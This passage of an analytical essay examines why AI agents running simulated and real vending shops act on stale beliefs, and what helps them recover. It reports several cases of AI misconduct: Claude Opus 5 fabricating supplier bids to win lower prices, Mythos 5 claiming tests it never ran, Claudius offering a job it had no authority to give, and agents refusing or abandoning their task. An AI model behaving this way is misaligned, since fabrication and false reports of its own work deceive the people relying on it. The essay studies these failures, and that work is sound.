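A clearer message might have prevented the mistake. The confirmation could have given a delivery window, or the sub-agent could have reported that the order was due that day but had not arrived. Vending-Bench 2 explains when goods appear in the inventory. On this view, the original test partly measured how well agents coped with an unexplained quirk, and its failures are weak evidence of how agents would perform in shops with better order tracking.

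This objection is strong for the restocking order but much weaker for what followed. The failed restock took longer than an inventory query, but it gave the agent the same information, that the cans were not in storage. The agent then no longer had to rely on the date. It could have waited for the arrival email or checked again later, and the delay would have done little harm.

The afternoon delivery doesn't explain the other cases either. Haiku's goods had been in storage for weeks while it kept demanding a refund, and Sonnet's mistake about the location didn't involve delivery times. Shi and colleagues had orders arrive before the agent's working day began, yet a Kimi K3 agent still planned 49 restocking requests that the warehouse couldn't fill. The simulator's timing probably made phantom deliveries more common in Vending-Bench, so their frequency there is a poor guide to real shops,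 but the timing doesn't explain why an agent would never check again.

Backlund and Petersson write that a human could fully recover from the restocking error, but their human baseline is limited evidence for this. It consists of one person who played for five hours, using a chat interface in place of the model and knowing only what the instructions and the simulator revealed. That person sold 344 items, so they must have received at least one delivery and put it in the machine. Backlund and Petersson don't say whether the person ever tried to restock too early.

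The participant estimated that they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, but this is only their own assessment. One successful run is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, so a single run would probably have made it look successful too. Most people would still plausibly look in the storage room again before writing to the FBI, but this test doesn't establish that.

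### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything before every action would also be a mistake, because each tool call uses simulated time and some of the run's 2,000 messages. A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile.

Suppose that at eight on Thursday morning, p is the probability that the cans are not in storage yet. An inventory query takes c minutes, and a failed restock wastes L minutes. If the agent restocks at once, it can expect to lose p × L minutes. If it checks first, it always spends c minutes but avoids the failed restock. Checking is therefore better when

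c < p × L

Backlund and Petersson don't say how long each tool takes, so the times below are illustrative. The query takes 5 minutes in each case.

| Chance that the cans are late | Time lost if the restock fails | Expected loss without a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25 minutes | 17.5 minutes | Check first |
| 10% | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Restock at once |
| 10% | 300 minutes | 30 minutes | Check first |

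If a late delivery could lose the agent 25 minutes, the query is worth making when the chance of a late delivery is above 20%. In the last row, a failed restock leads to five hours of emails to people who don't exist. An agent that tends to react this way should check even when a late delivery is unlikely.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for agents that rely on stored information. In one example, an agent has a shipping address that it saved 60 days ago. It can reasonably use the address without checking to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The address is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm with the valuable shipment.

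They also show that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. An inventory query is useless if the agent will order the restock whatever the answer is. If a check is so unreliable, and the possible loss so large, that even a positive result wouldn't justify acting, the agent should hold off without checking.

Wang and colleagues tested a program that applies this reasoning in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. Agents that never checked completed 68.2% of their tasks, and agents that checked everything completed 74.6%. Agents using the program completed 73.9% and spent 38% less on checks than those that checked everything. The program was also more cautious, allowing 44% of proposed actions compared with 63% when agents checked everything.

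The hard part for a language model may be estimating the probability p. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize and each look inside a box shrinks the prize by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 10%, the best strategy is to keep looking until one box has more than a 90% chance of holding the prize. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow the best strategy when the researchers gave it the probabilities.

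The models did worse when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was about 62 percentage points before the researchers corrected for it. An agent can therefore judge correctly how long a check would take and still skip it because it is overconfident. If it treats the promised date as certain, it sets p to zero, and a five-minute query looks like a waste of time.

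### Do agents notice that information has aged?

In Vending-Bench, Sonnet often asked its sub-agent after a restock what it had done, while the other models generally assigned the task and didn't follow up. But Sonnet also produced the run that ended with a report to the FBI, so asking questions did not reliably protect it from a wrong conclusion.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether agents know when to check again. In each test conversation, an agent has already used a tool, some time passes, and the user asks a question that depends on the earlier result. The agent can answer from that result or call a tool again. The 76 scenarios range from stock markets, where prices change within seconds, to archives that hardly change.

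At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored 18 models on how often they matched that preference, giving equal weight to cases where people wanted a new check and cases where they didn't, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

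The timestamps made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case, so the models did not become much better at choosing when to check. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough measure of age. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect.

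These models date from 2025 or earlier, and answering a user's question is different from running a shop. *AgentTime* (2026) cites the results as evidence that telling agents the time is not enough. The results make it plausible that knowing the date would not by itself lead a Vending-Bench agent to check the storage room again.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a business decision. The agent inherits six short notes, each linked to a source record, and may inspect two of the records. According to one note, a targeted discount lost customers and must not be used again. A newer record withdraws that warning, but the agent learns this only if it looks up the note's source. A competitor then cuts its price, which gives the agent a reason to use the discount.

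The agents' main failure in the first experiment was not checking the source of the warning. They looked it up in only 20.1% of cases, although choosing two records at random would have included it a third of the time. When the warning was out of date, they followed it in 116 of 150 decisions. In all 32 cases where they chose to inspect the source, they acted on the current record. They also did so in 145 of 150 cases when Nakayashiki supplied that record in place of one they had chosen.

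The wording of the note made a large difference. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, agents looked up the source in 66.9% of cases. Agents seem less likely to check a statement that sounds settled, and both "expected Thursday" and Haiku's "undelivered" can become such statements in an agent's notes.

This is a single-author study of constructed scenarios, and its limit on checks affects the results. In a later experiment, agents inspected the source of the warning in 17.0% of cases when they could open two records and 88.7% when they could open four. Vending-Bench sets no comparable limit on inventory queries, so current models might check more readily there. The model may also make a difference. In RetailBench's supermarket, GPT-5.5 nearly always made the required checks, while Grok-4.3 never made the full set.

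New information doesn't always correct an old belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later evidence made stored information about a user out of date. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it, or accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes agents that similarly neglect what they observe as they move through simulated rooms and handle objects. An agent with this weakness could query the inventory every hour and still act on an outdated stock figure.

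*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures how often agents keep using commands that stopped working after a rule change. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93 such calls per task, and Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67. When the researchers added other difficulties to the rule change, Claude Sonnet 5 made 5.32. An agent may discover the change through its first outdated call, much as a failed restock shows that a delivery is late, but repeated calls are closer to Haiku's daily emails.

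Newer models do better when they are sent information. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports that modern models can already handle several tasks at once and react to new events without special training, in settings that include system monitoring and video games. Its software passes updates to the model while the model works. A Vending-Bench agent gets its notices in the morning, so it has to query the inventory to find out in the afternoon whether a delivery has arrived.

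## Why some agents recover, and what helps them

A false belief about a delivery costs a shop very little if the agent drops it the next morning. The damage depends on how often an agent forms such beliefs and how long it keeps them. Let U be the average number of days before an agent next gets its stock wrong, and D the average number of days until it notices. Over a long run, the share of days on which it is wrong is

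D / (U + D)

Suppose one agent makes a mistake after every ten good days and corrects it a day later, so it is wrong on about 9% of days. Another goes 100 days without a mistake but takes 60 days to correct the next one, so it is wrong on 37.5% of days. Checking storage before each restock prevents some mistakes, which raises U, the average time between them. A regular stock count catches the mistakes that still get through, which lowers D, the average time they last.

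### Gemini 2.0 Flash and the date on an email

Backlund and Petersson found that agents in Vending-Bench rarely recovered after going off course, but some did. The example they print is from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker models in the test. Its five runs started with $500 each and ended with an average net worth of $338.08.

In this run, the agent had tried to stock the machine before its goods arrived. At message 245 of 2,000, it wrote that the business had failed and that it could no longer continue. The software kept sending the instruction to carry on, but the agent gave no useful reply for hundreds of messages. By message 970 it was begging for something to do, and offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine.

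At message 1,002 the agent is writing about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. The character barely notices a new email and assumes it is one more shipping notice for products it can't reach. It opens the inbox anyway because it has nothing to lose. At message 1,081 the character looks again at an email it has already seen and notices the date, which is after its failed attempt to stock the machine.

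The date showed that the earlier restock had failed because the goods had not arrived yet. They had since arrived, and the agent asked its sub-agent to restock again. This time it worked, and the machine made some sales.

The story was partly inaccurate. In it, the agent calls the failed attempt a `force_stock_machine()` command, but Backlund and Petersson list no tool with that name, so the agent may have made it up. Its conclusion about the delivery was still right, and the successful restock confirmed it.

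The agent discovered the date 836 messages after it declared failure, and those messages made up 42% of the run's allowance. They probably cost the business little money, because plain-text replies don't advance the simulated clock. A real shop would have owed rent for that time. Backlund and Petersson don't give the run's final balance or say how much the machine sold after the restock.

### What the other runs lacked

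Three of the failed runs show what Gemini 2.0 Flash did differently.

| Run | Information after the failure | Tool use after the failure | Treatment of contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Its inbox, including the delivery email | Little for a long time, then a second restock | Ignored the email at first, then compared dates |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortest run | The daily fee, then only the instruction to continue | Emails to outsiders, then none | Called the fee theft |
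| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The supplier's replies, but no second look at storage | Frequent until late in the run | Called the replies evasive |
| o3-mini, worst run | Eventually only the instruction to continue | None that worked for about 1,300 messages | Not shown in the published excerpt |

Because Sonnet refused to continue and o3-mini's tool calls were broken, neither agent received new information about the shop that could have corrected its false belief.

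Frequent tool calls don't protect an agent from a false belief if none of them can contradict it. Haiku, for example, stayed active. At messages 1,319 and 1,781, it told its sub-agent to prepare its legal campaign, including a court filing and a press release. The sub-agent had no tools for court papers, but it could list what was in the machine and stock the machine from storage. A single instruction to fill the machine would have shown Haiku that its goods had arrived.

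Reading new messages isn't enough to correct a false belief. Gemini 2.0 Flash had already seen the delivery email before it noticed the date, and at first such emails only reminded it of products it thought it couldn't get. It held this belief until it compared the email's date with the date of its own failed attempt.

It also helped that Gemini could test its belief by trying a second restock, which would fail again if the products really were out of reach. Sonnet had no such test for its belief that the business had been closed and plundered, since that belief could explain the fee either way.

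The change to storytelling may have contributed to the recovery. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors makes further errors more likely, and a new format could have interrupted the run of refusals. But Sonnet also changed format, and it never went back to running the shop.

These four runs come from four different models, and Backlund and Petersson chose the excerpts because they were striking, so the comparison can suggest causes of recovery but can't establish them. Comparing Sonnet's best run with its shortest is slightly more informative, because the model and tools were the same. In the best run, the agent checked its balance daily and questioned the sub-agent throughout. That routine would reveal a failed restock the same day, although the published excerpts don't show whether this run had one.

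Other agents checked on the shop less often as the simulation went on. Daily tool use fell in all the stronger models, with a clear drop after about 120 days. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the fall for Sonnet and o3-mini to runs ending. But o3-mini also hardly used its tools for long periods, and its net worth fell at around the same time. During parts of its best run, it only skipped to the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers.

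### Project Vend's second phase

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's Claudius invented a colleague and a payment account. It got new tools for the second phase, according to Anthropic's December 2025 report. They included a customer relationship management system to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The inventory now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could also check prices and delivery details in a web browser, set itself reminders, and create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. A person still had to approve every purchase.

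Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop added a second site in San Francisco and opened one each in New York and London.

Anthropic counts forced procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. Its later instructions made it check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but the promises were more realistic. This directly addresses unverified assumptions, because the agent no longer decides for itself whether to check.

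It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the procedures and tools, because the model changed along with them. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first phase, then on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions and kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so the two phases are not sharply separated. Its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Anthropic describes no trial of the new tools with the old model, or of the new model without the tools. Its evidence compares results before and after all these changes, and it relies on its own judgement about which ones mattered.

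One addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Seymour.

Seymour wasn't much of a check on the facts either. In one message to Claudius, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target, with $12,287.25 still to go, when the remaining amount should have been $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is harmless and may have come from combining figures from different times, but it shows that running totals can drift even in a shop with better records.

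Seymour and Claudius sometimes talked all night. In one exchange Seymour announced an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius congratulated it, but Anthropic lists shops in only three cities on two continents. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Seymour mostly encouraged Claudius, while an inventory query or a human colleague could have supplied a fact that neither agent had.

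Claudius still formed false beliefs about the business. During a vote to name the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to put Seymour back in charge.

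In another case, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius wanted to message the unidentified thieves and offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. It backed down when a colleague pointed this out. It also planned a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

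A person ended each of these episodes. In Vending-Bench, nobody could tell Sonnet that the business was still open. Some of the difference between the real shop and the simulated one may therefore come from the human colleagues rather than the agent.

### What Vending-Bench 2 scores can show

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025 with better tools for notes and reminders, but also made the simulated shop harder to run. Epoch AI lists its difficulties as late deliveries, failed deliveries, suppliers that work against the agent, and customers who demand refunds. In the original benchmark, an agent that waited for a late order would usually get it, but in the new version the order may never arrive, so the agent has to find out whether it is still coming.

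The score has also changed, and is now the money balance at the end of the simulated year, averaged over five runs. Unsold goods no longer count, so money spent on forgotten stock is lost unless the agent sells that stock before the year ends.

Balances have still risen quickly. In early August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 over a year of competitive operation. GPT-6 Astra averages about $15,500 on the current leaderboard. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulation, about four times as much. The estimate doesn't imply that anyone has earned this amount.

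A higher balance doesn't show that an agent has stopped forming false beliefs. GPT-6 Astra gained about $41 a day on average. If it had misjudged one delivery a month and lost a full day's gain each time, the mistakes would have cost about $490 over the year, or 3% of its final balance. Better prices or cheaper suppliers could easily offset a loss of that size.

The score also doesn't reward accuracy as such. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reached its record while fabricating bids from suppliers. An agent that invents a rival offer to get a lower price may know that the offer doesn't exist, and the simulation rewards it for lying.

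### More notes and more reasoning

We can learn more about what the note-taking tools achieve from the traces of a weaker performer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". The agent starts with $500, so it must have earned most of that money first. A run can therefore be profitable for months and still contain an expensive false belief.

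Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and created a dozen overlapping ones, with names such as `biz_state` and `BUSINESS_STATE`. Andon Labs counts this as wasted time. The duplication could also mislead the agent about its stock, because if it updates one note and later opens another, it gets an old figure that looks current. A single record that gives the time and source of each figure would be safer.

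The agent also left its machine mostly empty much of the time, while Opus 4.7 kept its machine stocked. The published description doesn't show whether the agent believed its machine was full or knew it wasn't and did nothing.

Andon Labs was surprised by the result and tested Opus 4.8 again at a lower reasoning setting, where it did much better. At the highest setting, the model had produced about five times as much reasoning text, so its context window filled sooner and the software compacted the history more than twice as often. Compaction replaces older messages with a shorter version, and details can get lost each time. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the agent retained information for longer when it reasoned less.

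This is close to a controlled experiment, since the model and the shop stayed the same, but the amount of reasoning and the number of compactions changed together. Compaction also can't explain the whole gap between the two versions, because Opus 4.8 at the lower setting used about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at its highest and still earned less. Anthropic also trained Opus 4.8 without a component that had taught Opus 4.7 business skills and resistance to adversarial agents.

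The effect didn't carry over to the next model, Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same at every reasoning setting and always well below Opus 4.7 (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Reducing reasoning is therefore not a general remedy, though the Opus 4.8 result is a good reason to look at what a summary leaves out.

### Skipped checks in newer models

Andon Labs' posts on these models mainly cover earnings, collusion and deception. The clearest recent examples of missed checks come from software and research work and appear in Anthropic's system cards, the safety and capability reports it publishes with new models.

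In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists ways in which Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers. The model reported that a software release was healthy without checking it enough, and said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. In another case, it risked disrupting a meeting because it had not checked its memory, which contained a solution. These resemble an unverified assumption, a fabricated result and an unread note, even though Mythos 5, from June 2026, is far more capable than the models in the original Vending-Bench.

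Opus 4.8's card has similar examples. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes most of them as the model fabricating, failing to follow instructions, skipping easy checks, or ignoring corrections. Ignored corrections are the most relevant to recovery, because the agent keeps its false belief even after receiving evidence against it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model also made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. Such overconfidence makes an agent less likely to check its beliefs.

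None of these examples involves a shop, and Anthropic picked the ones about research to illustrate shortcomings, so they don't show how common the problem is. They still make it unlikely that better models alone have removed it.

### Counting the shelves

Shops run by people also work from wrong records. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer. They found that 65% did not match the stock in the store.

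That figure isn't comparable to an agent's error rate, because a record that is off by one unit counts as inaccurate, and a shop can trade for years with thousands of such records. But it does show that false records are common in retail. Shops manage them by sending someone to count the stock, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. Haiku didn't suspect one, but a fixed rule to check storage every Monday would have corrected its false belief within a week.

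An inventory query in Vending-Bench returns the true stock level, whereas in a real shop it returns a recorded one, which can be wrong because of theft, breakage or misplaced goods.

An inventory record can itself be wrong, as may have happened when an employee reported thefts from Claudius's fridge. If people had taken items without paying, the inventory would have listed goods that were no longer there. Claudius could have asked someone to count the remaining stock, then corrected the record. According to Anthropic, it asked which items were missing only so that it could demand payment from the thieves. In a real shop, an agent that checks the inventory before each restock therefore also needs a person to count the shelves periodically and update the record to match.

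### Experiments that change one thing

Backlund and Petersson varied the size of GPT-4o mini's context window, the opening balance and the daily fee, with five runs for each change. These tests show whether an agent does better when it has more room for error.

| Change | Effect on units sold |
|---|---|
| Opening balance of $100 in place of $500 | Clearly fewer |
| Opening balance of $2,500 | Slightly more, within a wide spread |
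| Daily fee of $5 in place of $2 | Less progress, with every run over before day 100 |
| No daily fee | No increase |

More money gives an agent longer to notice that its goods have arrived, but GPT-4o mini made little use of the extra time. With no fee to pay, it tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day. This is evidence against financial pressure causing these failures, at least in this model. Sonnet's messages grew more alarmed as its supposed deadline approached, so a stronger model might have gained more from having no fee.

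Tests outside simulated shops support forced checks more directly. Agents in Wang and colleagues' ToolSandbox experiment completed more tasks when they checked everything than when they never checked, whereas general reminders had little effect in tests by Cheng and colleagues. A procedure of the kind Claudius had to follow would require an agent to check the storage inventory before every restock, rather than just remind it that deliveries may be late.

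Software can also check the record and give the agent the result. Nakayashiki's agents nearly always acted on the current record when software gave it to them. In AutoVend, the simulator explains each rejected restock. Kimi K3 waited for its delivery, but GLM-5.3-Flash repeated its rejected requests five days later.

None of these experiments measured how long an agent that already held a false belief about a running shop took to recover with and without a given remedy. Vending-Bench would suit such a test. If its instruction to continue had included the day's stock, balance and open status, Sonnet would have seen each time that the business was still open, without having to ask.
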